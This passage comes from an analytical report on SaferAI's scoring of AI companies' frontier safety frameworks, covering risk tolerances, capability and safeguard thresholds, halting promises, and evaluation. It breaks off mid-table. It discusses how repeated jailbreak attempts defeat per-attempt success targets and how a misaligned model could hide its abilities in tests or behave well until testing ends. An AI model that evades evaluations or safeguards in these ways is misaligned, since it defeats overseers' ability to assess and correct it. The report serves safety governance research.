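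The table shows the scores given by Stelling and colleagues. Their main text gives overall tolerance scores only for Meta, OpenAI and xAI, so the other companies' overall scores come from the appendix, as do some of the scores on single criteria.

| Company | Described in words | Probabilities attached | Setting a tolerance, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 16% |
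| xAI | 50% | 0% | 13% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 9% |
| Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, Amazon | 25% | 0% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| NVIDIA, Naver, Cohere | 10% | 0% | 3% |

Every company scores 0% for setting a fully numerical risk tolerance, and as of March 2026 none had published a numerical tolerance in its framework. Every company also scores 0% for justifying a tolerance looser than those in other industries. Google DeepMind scores 10% on consultation for drawing on outside research and information from industry forums, and the others score 0%.

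Meta leads this category because it lists, for each area of risk, the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. But Meta does not state what probability of these outcomes it would accept. Taken literally, a duty to prevent an outcome means accepting no risk of it, which no company that releases a capable model can promise.

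OpenAI and xAI put numbers on severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for catastrophic misuse is "more than one hundred deaths" or damage above $1 billion, whether from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure or a weapon of mass destruction. A chemical attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would therefore count as catastrophic under xAI's definition but fall short of severe harm under OpenAI's. Neither company says what probability of these harms it would accept. OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to accept the remaining risk to the company's leadership.

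Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". It does not specify how much risk it accepts from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It calls its thresholds for that danger exploratory and says "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". Google DeepMind at least states clearly that it has not set a limit, which most companies don't do in their frameworks.

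SaferAI is asking for more than the companies agreed to in Seoul, so none of this breaks their promise. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which risk would become intolerable, but, as Koessler and colleagues note, they could define these by model capabilities, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used, as well as by estimates of risk.

### A small part of the score

Risk tolerance counts for 8.75 of the 100 points in the overall rating, which is surprisingly little given how much importance SaferAI attaches to it. The three criteria on definition are worth about 2.3 points each, and the two on process about 0.9 each. Meta has the highest score on tolerance, which contributes about two points to its total of 21. If Anthropic published a complete numerical tolerance for every risk, its overall score would rise from 34% to about 40%.

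One criterion elsewhere in the rating, worth another 3.25 points, also depends on a tolerance. To meet it, a company must show that its thresholds and safeguards keep risk below the tolerance. Even counting those points, a company could state no tolerance and lose only 12 points in total.

The rating also gives no marks for choosing a strict limit. A company that announced it would accept a 10% yearly chance of a million deaths could get full marks on all three definition criteria. It would lose marks only on the criterion about justifying a looser tolerance than other industries, which is worth less than a point. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria check whether a process is present and cannot detect one that is too permissive. This fits SaferAI's argument, which is about disclosure, but a high tolerance score does not show how safe the company intends to be.

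### Why xAI fell from 57% to 13%

In July 2025, xAI scored far higher than the other companies on this part of the rating. The Future of Life Institute's score sheet from that month, which uses the same weights and similarly worded criteria, shows xAI at 57% for setting a risk tolerance, Meta at 24% and OpenAI at 16%. By March 2026, xAI's score was 13%.

| Criterion | xAI, July 2025 | xAI, March 2026 |
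|---|---|---|
| Described in words | 90% | 50% |
| Probabilities attached | 75% | 0% |
| Probability and severity both numerical | 50% | 0% |

xAI's document did change in between. It replaced a draft from February 2025 with a final version in August, and Stelling and colleagues report that the final version dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. However, their list of the changes that lowered xAI's scores covers outside testing and discretionary language, and does not mention tolerance. The final version also still contains xAI's figures for deaths and damages.

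The wording of the criteria also changed. The July sheet required a tolerance for "most" risks, and the later version required one for "all". xAI has not set a risk tolerance for loss of control, so the new wording could explain much of the fall in its score from 90% to 50%. The raters may also have become stricter. Meta's score on the same criterion fell from 90% to 75%, although Stelling and colleagues say only that xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study.

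The other two drops are harder to explain. A change from "most" to "all" should not lower a score from 75% to zero when raters can give partial credit. Perhaps the draft gave some likelihoods that xAI later removed, or the July raters counted the draft's numerical capability thresholds as a tolerance and the later raters did not. The published explanations don't show why the scores fell. At least part of the 44-point fall seems to come from the rating rather than from xAI retreating from a promise.

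xAI's new score may also be a little harsh. OpenAI gets 10% on the probability criterion because it gives figures for severe harm, even though it attaches no probability to them. xAI does much the same but gets 0%. If xAI also got 10% on that criterion, its score would match OpenAI's 16%.

The fall in its tolerance score lowered xAI's overall score by nearly four points, to 16%. If the tolerance score had stayed at its July level and nothing else had changed, xAI would have scored about 20%, level with Google DeepMind.

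### Measuring risk against competitors

Several companies judge their models partly by marginal risk, the amount a model adds to the danger that already exists, taking into account what other companies have released. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Google DeepMind compares its models with those that are "widely available". Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest in persuading the US government to regulate. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI also has a marginal risk clause.

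Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors, a provision that version 2.0 did not have. Stelling and colleagues say this weakened the company's mark for describing its risk tolerance, but the mark was already 10% on the Future of Life Institute's sheet and is 10% now.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If criminals can already use a competitor's unprotected model, a company that holds back an equally capable one loses customers and protects almost nobody. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in 2025 that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

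Some comparison is also unavoidable, because people launched cyberattacks long before language models existed. For dangers like this, Koessler and colleagues think a limit should usually apply to the increase in risk that AI causes. They want companies to state that increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

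Whether a company is within its risk tolerance depends on the baseline it chooses. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, any one of which would create the 9.5% yearly risk from the worked example. Measured against a world without such models, each exceeds a 1% tolerance. But once one company has released its model, the next adds very little risk, because the criminals already have what they need. The first company can use the same reasoning if it expects the other four to release theirs within months. All five could then release their models, each claiming to be within its tolerance, while the public faces a yearly risk of 9.5%.

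Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Stelling and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem, in which one company lowers its standards and so lowers the baseline against which others measure themselves. SaferAI's checklist therefore says that a company should not use other companies' risk tolerances to judge whether its own safeguards are adequate.

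A single company can't solve this by dropping its clause, since its competitors may release their models anyway. But it could publish two estimates of the risk its model adds, one compared with a world without advanced AI and one compared with its competitors' models. Readers could then see when the first is large even though the second is small. Reducing the total risk would require an agreement between the companies or a rule that binds them all.

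### Whether the estimates are good enough

Koessler and colleagues favour stated limits on risk, but they also set out the main objections. The most serious is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, because there is no record of accidents. The information forecasters need is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious groups and on society's weak points. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose 2024 work Stelling and colleagues cite, has also questioned whether the measurements behind safety frameworks are valid.

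The worked example shows how much this matters. A tenfold error is easy to imagine when experts have so little evidence.

| Chance of success per attempt | Yearly chance of major damage | Safeguards needed for a 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | None |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | Stop 9 in 10 successful attempts |
| 5% | 64% | Stop 99 in 100 successful attempts |

The same tolerance could require no safeguards at all or safeguards that may not exist, depending on a guess.

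For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that limits on risk should "inform, but not determine" decisions. A company would use its limit to help choose capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because tests of a model's abilities are much less uncertain than estimates of the harm it might do. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company would not automatically have to stop, but it might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

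SaferAI's benchmark is stricter, because Campos and colleagues want development to halt whenever safeguards cannot keep risk within the tolerance. The two rules can lead to different decisions when an uncertain estimate is just above the limit. The looser rule would let the company go ahead because it doubted the estimate or expected large benefits, which is the kind of discretion SaferAI wants to remove. But the company might stop work under the stricter rule because of an estimate that its own analysts would not claim is accurate to within a factor of ten. For now the looser rule seems more realistic, provided that the company publishes both the estimate and its reasons for going ahead. Both groups want the company to state a limit, so the objection is stronger against automatic halts than against disclosure.

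SaferAI accepts that the estimates need work. Alongside its first ratings, it announced a project to develop better methods, starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks. It explained that there was little public work on the risk models, expert surveys and baseline data that such estimates require.

The related worry that numbers make guesswork look precise applies to the estimate of risk but not to the tolerance. A company can decide to accept no more than a 1% chance without measuring anything, just as it can decide to spend no more than $1 million. It cannot honestly claim that the actual risk is 0.8%, but it can give a range, and Koessler and colleagues count ranges such as 1–5% as a legitimate way to express likelihood. SaferAI's checklist asks for a confidence level and, where possible, a safety margin. If the range ran from 1% to 64%, as in the table, the company would have to admit that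 it could not show the risk was within its tolerance.

A stated limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A company that cannot quietly raise its limit can still change the assumptions behind its estimate, and Koessler and colleagues fear that the calculation would then give the result it wanted "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest splitting the question among outside assessors. For a biological attack, each assessor might estimate how much a model helps with one stage: having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it or releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage will find it harder to influence the total. SaferAI could reply that competing companies already have reasons to underestimate risk, and that outsiders can correct a published underestimate more easily than a private one.

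Some people object that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has countless uses that its supplier cannot foresee or control. Koessler and colleagues take this objection seriously but compare it to a familiar problem in law, where causing a harm is often not enough to make someone responsible for it. A regulator could decide which effects count, for example by including attacks by criminals who use the model and excluding harm to workers displaced by AI.

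### Legal exposure

A numerical tolerance could also cause a company legal trouble. If it promised to keep a risk below 1% and an internal estimate later put it at 2%, a regulator or an injured party could use both numbers against the company. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to break. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, which makes the concern more concrete, although it isn't clear how the law would treat an uncertain estimate that exceeds a stated limit.

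Stelling and colleagues agree that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but answer that this exposure is the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. That is a fair view of what frameworks are for, but it gives a company little reason to be the first to publish a number, because it would bear the legal risk alone while its competitors stayed silent. A legal requirement for every company to publish a tolerance would remove that disadvantage.

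A company with good risk estimates and a stated numerical tolerance could show that some of its safeguards were unnecessary. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to catastrophe and rarely asked how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, because criminals may never get access to the model, or society may improve its defences in time.

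### Who should choose the limit

Most of the people who would die in a catastrophe caused by AI are not the company's customers or shareholders, and nobody has asked them what risk they would accept. Choosing a risk tolerance also means answering moral questions. Koessler and colleagues list the value of a human life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be when little is certain. They conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the tolerance, and Campos and colleagues agree.

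Regulators have also found these choices hard. According to Koessler and colleagues, most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. Shipping regulators are a rare example of using systematic cost-benefit analysis. They calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, using airline revenue to measure benefit, and applied the ratio to ships. This would be hard to repeat for AI, because much of its potential benefit, such as scientific discoveries, may never appear in a company's revenue.

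Both groups still want companies to state a risk tolerance until a regulator sets one. Companies already decide how much risk to accept each time they release a model, so asking them to publish the limit gives them no new power. A published number might come to look legitimate simply because it is official company policy. SaferAI's criterion on consulting the public and regulators is meant to guard against this, but it is worth less than one point in the overall rating.

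Limits set by individual companies also don't control the total risk. Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, but each company can set a limit only for itself. If all twelve rated companies each ran a 1% yearly risk of causing a disaster, and those risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 11% a year. To keep the total at 1%, each company would have to stay below about 0.08%, and someone with authority over all twelve would have to divide the 1% among them.

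## Thresholds and safeguards: when companies must act and what they promise to do

No test directly shows whether an AI model's risk is within tolerance, so companies rely on pairs of thresholds. Once a model crosses a key risk indicator (KRI) threshold, its safeguards must meet a key control indicator (KCI) threshold. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company must be able to stop criminals from stealing the model or getting that guidance from it.

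Most of the twelve companies that SaferAI rates have left their thresholds for key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs) vague. With vague KRI thresholds, they can put off having to act, and they can declare their safeguards good enough whenever they like because the KCI thresholds are vague too.

### When a model counts as dangerous

Microsoft sorts its models into four risk levels for each danger. According to passages METR quotes from its framework, a model reaches the "high" level for weapons if it gives an expert "meaningful uplift" in creating a new chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, or gives someone with moderate skills the same help with a known one. Uplift is the improvement over what the person could do without the model. Stelling and colleagues find that most companies use wording like this without specifying how much uplift is meaningful.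 Two engineers could read the same test results, put the model at different levels and both be following the policy. Microsoft prefers descriptions to numbers because they offer "important flexibility" while risk assessment methods are still developing.

OpenAI has a measurable threshold for AI self-improvement. A model crosses it if it lets the company make an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. If such an advance took 25 weeks in 2024, the threshold would be five weeks. People can still disagree about what counts as an equally large advance.

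The drawback of this threshold is its delay. At five weeks per advance, a company that waits four months to see whether the pace holds will have built three new generations of models before it has to act. Anthropic's comparable threshold, in its May 2025 policy, avoids the delay because a projection is enough to trigger it. Anthropic estimates that effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for more efficient methods, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model crosses the threshold if it achieves roughly two years of that growth in one year, or about 1,000-fold (35²). SaferAI's raters found this precise but noted that Anthropic doesn't explain how it would measure that growth.

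In the appendix, both companies get 25% for numerical KRI thresholds, because most of their other thresholds are in words. Amazon also gets 25%, and no company scores higher. Eight of the twelve get 10% or less. Amazon's framework uses the phrase "material uplift", but it refers to uplift studies, which are controlled trials comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a set of laboratory tasks unaided and 18% complete them with the model. Amazon's method would show a difference of eight percentage points, but its framework gives no way to tell whether that is material. Specifying the smallest difference that counts as material would make the threshold usable.

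The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares what a novice could do with its model to what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the online resources of 2023 and assumes that attackers have funding and up to a year. Amazon counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which could come to include whatever its competitors release. A fixed date is better because the threshold then stays the same as other companies release new models.

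For thresholds described in words, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta share the highest score, 50%. All three define several levels of danger, each with its own response, whereas Google DeepMind gets 25% because it has a single critical level for most risks. Anthropic also has an early checkpoint for its two thresholds on automated AI research. It considers both ruled out if a model cannot do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This checkpoint is easy to test, but the raters wanted a justification for the two-to-eight-hour range.

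The risk from a model can grow even if the model doesn't change, for instance if criminals get better tools for using it. SaferAI therefore wants companies to also have KRIs for the outside world, such as the number of successful cyberattacks that involve AI. Google DeepMind scores 50% for taking account of "model independent information", including how much it has sped up its own AI research. Meta scores 25% for recognising that a lack of money may become less of an obstacle to misuse. The other ten companies score 10% or less.

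### What the safeguards must achieve

A KCI threshold is a target that a company's safeguards must meet together, such as keeping a model's weights from a criminal gang. Encrypting the weights is one safeguard that helps meet that target. G42 scores highest for security targets stated in words, with 90%. At one of its levels, it must be "highly unlikely" that anyone, including organised criminals and state-sponsored groups, could obtain the weights. Google DeepMind and Meta both score 75%. Google DeepMind uses the security levels developed by RAND, an American research organisation, and Meta specifies who may have access at each level. OpenAI gets 10%, the lowest score that Stelling and colleagues mention, because it declines to say how much security is enough.

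Only two companies score above 0% for a numerical security target. Google DeepMind gets 50% for using RAND's security levels, although positions on a scale barely count as numerical targets. In the appendix, Anthropic gets 10% for estimating that its ASL-3 security standard will require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. This estimate describes effort, since a company could employ that many people on security and still have its model weights stolen.

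Deployment targets, which concern misuse by customers, are weaker on average. OpenAI scores highest, at 75%, for separating three goals: making its model resist jailbreaks (attempts to get around its safety training), detecting harmful use, and offering the riskiest abilities only to vetted customers. Anthropic gets 50%. Its ASL-3 standard requires that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to consistently get help with causing catastrophic harm, but the company sets no target for ASL-4. Meta gets 10% for promising to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate".

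No company scores above 10% for a numerical deployment target. Anthropic scores 10% for saying that good protection "might entail" catching a high proportion of harmful requests, without giving a figure. All five companies scored 0% on the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 score sheet.

Stelling and colleagues give a jailbreak success rate below 1% and a refusal rate above 99% as examples of what they are looking for. But a single percentage can mislead, because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and the success rate is *r*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

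| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Most attackers who tried 100 times would still jailbreak a model that met the 1% target. Real attackers would probably do better, because they learn from their failures. Closing an account after ten suspicious requests would give about as much protection as allowing 100 attempts but making each jailbreak ten times less likely to work, provided the attacker could not open another account. OpenAI's three goals therefore depend on one another, and a numerical target would have to cover all of them.

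A numerical target for safeguards might be that experienced testers, with 40 hours and 100 attempts at each question, get usable answers to fewer than 1% of a fixed set of dangerous questions. The result would go out of date whenever someone published a new jailbreak, so the company would have to date it and repeat the test. Every security test has this drawback, so it doesn't justify leaving out a number.

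### Whether each pair keeps risk within the tolerance

A company could define both thresholds precisely and still pair a dangerous capability with safeguards that are too weak, so SaferAI has a separate criterion for whether the safeguards are sufficient. For full marks, a company must show that residual risk stays below its risk tolerance once its safeguards meet the KCI threshold. It must also break the argument into measurable steps and say how confident it is in the result.

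No company can currently complete this argument, because none has a numerical tolerance to compare the residual risk with. The marks are for partial reasoning. Google DeepMind scores highest, at 50%, because it explains why each capability needs its level of security. For example, it argues that a thief could use a model that speeds up AI research to build still more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI, so it recommends much stronger security for such a model. This is a good reason for more security, but it doesn't show that the recommended level is enough.

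OpenAI and Meta get 25%. OpenAI mentions using threat models to decide whether safeguards are sufficient but gives little detail. Neither company justifies its thresholds in advance. The other nine get 10% or less. Anthropic, for example, excludes protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a state from the scope of ASL-3. This exclusion may be sensible, but the raters wanted a risk model to support it.

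Google DeepMind's lead on this criterion is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 sheet gave the company 90%, but a summary table in the appendix to the current study gives it 25%, the same as OpenAI and Meta.

### Promises to halt development

A company that cannot make its safeguards good enough is supposed to stop developing or deploying its model. In December 2025, METR counted nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. SaferAI uses a stricter criterion, which requires a firm commitment to pause, a process for pausing before the risk becomes unacceptable, and a process for withdrawing a model that is already in use. Stelling and colleagues give their highest score on this criterion, 50%, to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

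Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic would pause training of any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until it had that security. It was less strict about models already in use. If it could not protect one properly straight away, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve measures that were faster or simpler but gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic would withdraw the model only if no such measures were adequate, and it did not define them in advance. (It removed its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, after the period that SaferAI assessed.)

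OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its Critical threshold, the higher of its two main levels. It doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model it has already released, which would matter if people discovered a dangerous ability months later.

Meta clearly commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for models that meet its "uniquely enable" test. A model no more dangerous than one already on the market might therefore never trigger the commitment.

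xAI's promise is the weakest of the four. It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". xAI could leave the system running because the risk seemed justifiable, or for no stated reason at all. It is hard to see why this earns the same mark as Meta's commitment when the raters say they penalise discretionary language. The July 2025 sheet gave xAI 10% and Meta 90%, which seems closer to the difference between them.

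The summary table in the appendix also scores the four companies differently, with 75% for Meta, 50% for Anthropic and xAI, and 25% for OpenAI. A change of 25 percentage points on this criterion, or on the one about pairs, moves a company's score for risk analysis and evaluation by about three points (0.20 × 0.65 × 25). This explains why OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have different scores for that dimension in the main text and the appendix. The main text's dimension scores are therefore consistent with its own marks, but it is unclear which set the raters settled on last.

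Most of the other companies score 25% or less. Amazon promises several times not to deploy a dangerous model without safeguards, but some of those passages mention only public deployment, and it doesn't promise to stop development. Its own staff might keep using the model, and someone could steal it. Google DeepMind gets only 10% in the appendix, although METR lists it among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. METR records whether a policy has such conditions, while SaferAI scores how firmly they bind the company.

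Halting is the most demanding step a framework can require, yet the criterion for it is worth only 3.25 points out of 100. A company with one of the top marks on this criterion would lose less than two points if it deleted its promise to halt.

### Safeguards against theft and misuse

SaferAI scores safeguards separately from the targets they are supposed to meet. The table shows the score for describing a security target next to the scores for the three kinds of safeguard. Many of these scores appear only in the appendix.

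| Company | Security target, in words | Containment measures | Deployment measures | Assurance processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 40% | 40% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| G42 | 90% | 34% | 30% | 2% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 25% | 40% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 49% | 25% | 5% |
| Amazon | 50% | 74% | 25% | 10% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
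| NVIDIA | 25% | 30% | 19% | 7% |
| Magic | 50% | 6% | 15% | 5% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 25% | 19% | 15% | 0% |

The companies with the best security targets differ from those with the best containment measures. Meta describes how secure its models must be but says little about how it will secure them, while OpenAI describes its security in some detail but doesn't say how much would be enough. The if-then structure needs both, since outsiders can judge a company's measures only if they know the target, and a target gives little assurance if the company doesn't say how it will meet it.

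Containment scores range from 0% to 74%. Amazon and Microsoft score highest because they describe their security in detail. xAI and Naver both get 0%, and Naver describes no containment measures.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies describe containment more precisely than deployment measures because they can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. The best scores fit this explanation, at 74% for containment and 40% for deployment, but the medians are close, at about 28% and 25%. If established practice were the main reason, the typical company ought to benefit from it too. Amazon and Microsoft both sell cloud computing and had good reason to write down their security practices before they built frontier models, so the high scores may reflect those two businesses more than the field as a whole.

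Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 give less detail about their safeguards at higher risk levels. Anthropic's policy has specific ASL-2 security requirements in six areas, including offices, staff and suppliers, but it describes ASL-3 mostly through outcomes and examples. OpenAI details its security for models at the High level but not the Critical level. G42 defines its deployment measures for the first three levels but not the fourth. Anthropic says it can't yet tell which protections much more advanced models will need. That explanation is reasonable for distant capabilities, but Anthropic already had models in use under ASL-3.

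Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share the top score for deployment measures, 40%. Each gets 50% for defining the measures and 25% for proof that they work, and no company gets more than 25% for proof. To do better, a company would have to run experiments in advance showing, for instance, that a given amount of training makes a model resist 99.9% of jailbreaks. Companies instead promise to test later. Amazon and Microsoft will evaluate a model again once its safeguards are in place, and Anthropic will have people attack its safeguards. Meta also commits to stress-testing, but only for models it is not considering for release, which outsiders are least likely to misuse.

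Later testing is useful, and the safeguards may not exist early enough to test sooner. But the company will then judge the results when it has a finished model it wants to sell.

### Why loss of control scores lowest

Assurance processes address the case in which the model itself is the danger, while containment and deployment measures mainly protect against threats from people. The median score for assurance processes is 6%, and the highest is OpenAI's 30%.

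Developers can argue that such a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm, because their controls would prevent harm even if it tried, or because it is unlikely to try. OpenAI lists five conditions for misaligned models, including that a model "is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously". OpenAI will stop being able to make this first kind of argument as its models improve. Google DeepMind combines the first two arguments by trying to show that a model cannot reason effectively, in ways that nobody can monitor, about how to undermine human control.

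OpenAI scores 50% for both its conditions and its evidence, although Stelling and colleagues point out that both describe desirable behaviour rather than anything measurable. For evidence, the raters have in mind demonstrations with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to test whether a safeguard catches them, though a mathematical proof would also count. No framework contains either kind of evidence.

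Companies also need a plan for developing these methods in time. A good plan would identify the capability that makes them necessary, set technical milestones, and estimate when the company must reach each one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get 25% for saying that they intend to work on the problem, but neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind gives a date or a method. Anthropic promises that once a model can do all the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers, the company will write an "affirmative case" explaining how it has reduced the risk from misaligned goals to "acceptable levels". Google DeepMind says it is "actively researching approaches" for models at the higher of its two levels of misalignment risk.

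Google DeepMind scores highest, at 50%, on stating the assumptions behind its assurance methods. It recognises that assurance depends on assumptions, such as what a model is inclined to do, but does not state them for particular methods. SaferAI suggests two, that models do not hide their abilities in tests undetected and that their written reasoning reflects how they reach an answer. If either is false, a company could collect a lot of reassuring evidence about a dangerous model.

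The low scores have several causes, the most important being that nobody knows how to do this well. Stelling and colleagues accept that the vagueness may reflect reasonable uncertainty about an open research problem. Deception by a model is also harder to test for than misuse. A company can hire people to imitate criminals, but a deceptive model might behave perfectly until it was no longer being tested.

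Some companies also leave loss of control out of their frameworks. METR lists only cyber, chemical and biological risks for Meta, and only cyber and biological risks for G42. These companies lose marks under risk identification for the omission, and lose more here because they have no safeguards against loss of control. But xAI and Naver both include loss of control and still score 0%, so the omission is only part of the explanation.

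A company facing uncertainty can be excused for not having a solution, but it should still have a plan, because it can say at what point it would need a solution and what it will do if it doesn't have one by then.

### Finding out what a model can do

All these safeguards depend on the company noticing when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic scores highest for monitoring capabilities, at 64%, and Cohere scores 0%.

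A test can easily underestimate a model. If a model refuses to help with a weapon, testers may conclude that it can't, but someone who stole the model's weights could train it to stop refusing. Testers therefore need to put as much effort into eliciting a model's full capabilities as a real attacker would. They might test a version that wasn't trained to refuse requests, or train the model further on the dangerous task. OpenAI scores 90% for describing several such methods well, and Anthropic and Microsoft score 75%. xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere score 0%, and the same five are missing from METR's list of companies that address elicitation.

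The two counts differ much more on how often companies test. METR finds that nine policies address the timing or frequency of evaluations. SaferAI gives seven of the twelve companies 10% or less, because it wants a schedule that combines a fixed interval with a measure of progress. Testing at a fixed interval catches a model that has become more dangerous because people have built better tools around it, and the measure of progress catches a sudden jump in ability between scheduled tests. Anthropic specifies both and gets 100%, while Amazon, which says it tests on "an ongoing basis" and before major updates, gets 0%.

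Naver gets 90% for testing every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. But it scores 0% for elicitation, and it is one of the three companies whose policies METR does not list as having capability thresholds. Naver may therefore be testing often without finding a model's full abilities, and without a clear level at which the results would require it to act. OpenAI, by contrast, has the highest mark for elicitation in the appendix but 0% for frequency.

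Companies also have to allow for a model improving after testing, for example because someone connects it to new software or lets it spend longer on each problem. Anthropic and Microsoft score 50% here, the highest of any company. Anthropic takes account of widely available enhancements, and Microsoft repeats its evaluations at least every six months to look for new ones. To get full marks, a company would have to either explain its methods in detail or add a safety margin and justify the margin's size by forecasting how fast such improvements will come.

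### Finding out whether the safeguards still work

Safeguards can fail even if the model doesn't change, because attackers look for new ways around them. Anthropic and OpenAI score highest for monitoring their safeguards, at only 43%, and half the companies score 10% or less.

The main text gives Google DeepMind 75%, the highest score, for describing how it will monitor its safeguards, but the appendix gives it 50%. The 75% is probably a mistake or left over from another round of scoring, because the company's 27% for risk treatment can be reproduced only with the 50% figure. The higher score also doesn't fit the passage quoted to support it, which says that safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Such discretionary language usually lowers a company's score. Anthropic's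 commitment is firmer, since it must specify in advance what evidence would show that an ASL-3 model is operating within the accepted range of risk and must set up regular reviews, yet the appendix also gives Anthropic 50%.

### What outside evaluators may do and say

SaferAI gives credit for outside checks because companies that test their own models have reasons to prefer reassuring results. No company scores above 25% for letting outsiders review its plans for testing capabilities. Anthropic gets 50% and OpenAI 25% for having outsiders repeat the tests, but both companies still decide whether to involve them. OpenAI gets 50% for regular outside assessments of its safeguards. These assessments cover security but not misuse or loss of control. Anthropic also gets 50% on safeguards, for committing to publish its evaluation materials, which would let others try to repeat its work.

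Anthropic also scores highest for the transparency of its results, with 77%. It shares them in different forms with the public, the government, its staff and its board. OpenAI and Microsoft follow with 64% each. Google DeepMind gets 43% for "aiming" to tell the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety, but it doesn't commit to publishing its results.

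None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators write their reports independently, and all score 0% on this criterion. This makes the marks for outside testing less meaningful. An evaluator needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model and may want to be invited back. If the company can also edit the report, readers cannot tell whether a favourable conclusion is the evaluator's own.

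Companies have legitimate reasons to read a report before publication, since it might explain how to make a weapon or reveal trade secrets. A company could keep the right to remove such details and still promise not to change the conclusions or prevent publication. This would take little engineering work, and some companies may already agree to it in private contracts, which don't count toward the rating.

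### Looking for new risks after release

Once a model is public, many people will try things its developers didn't think of. A company should have a way to notice dangers its framework leaves out, and then update its risk models. Nine of the twelve companies score 10% or less on each of these tasks. Anthropic, which leads the overall ranking, gets 0% in the appendix for finding new risks.

Meta is the clear exception. It scores 50% for planning regular workshops and threat modelling exercises with experts, although the appendix lists this score as 75%. Meta doesn't say how often it will hold them and warns that their "exact format may vary". It scores 75% for how it will use the results, because it is prepared to add "entirely new risk domains" and design new tests for them.

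But Meta starts this process only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. A model that helped with most of the steps in a new kind of attack, but needed a human expert for one, would not trigger it.

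## Risk governance: who decides, who can object and who checks

Someone at the company has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough for release. SaferAI's twenty governance criteria cover who makes these decisions, who can object to them and who checks them afterwards.

SaferAI's benchmark gives these jobs to different people, as banks and other regulated industries do under the "three lines of defence" model. The managers who own the risks are the first line, the chief risk officer who challenges them is the second, and the internal auditors who check both are the third. The board oversees all three.

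Suppose tests put a new model just over a risk threshold a week before its launch. The launch manager has a reason to treat the model as just under it. A risk officer whose career doesn't depend on the launch can dispute that, the board can reverse the decision, and an auditor can later check whether the tests followed the company's rules. If one person holds all these roles, they may accept the more favorable interpretation without being dishonest.

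SaferAI divides governance into six parts. The last two columns of the table combine the marks from the summary table in the appendix to Stelling and colleagues' study.

| Part | Weight | What full marks require | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
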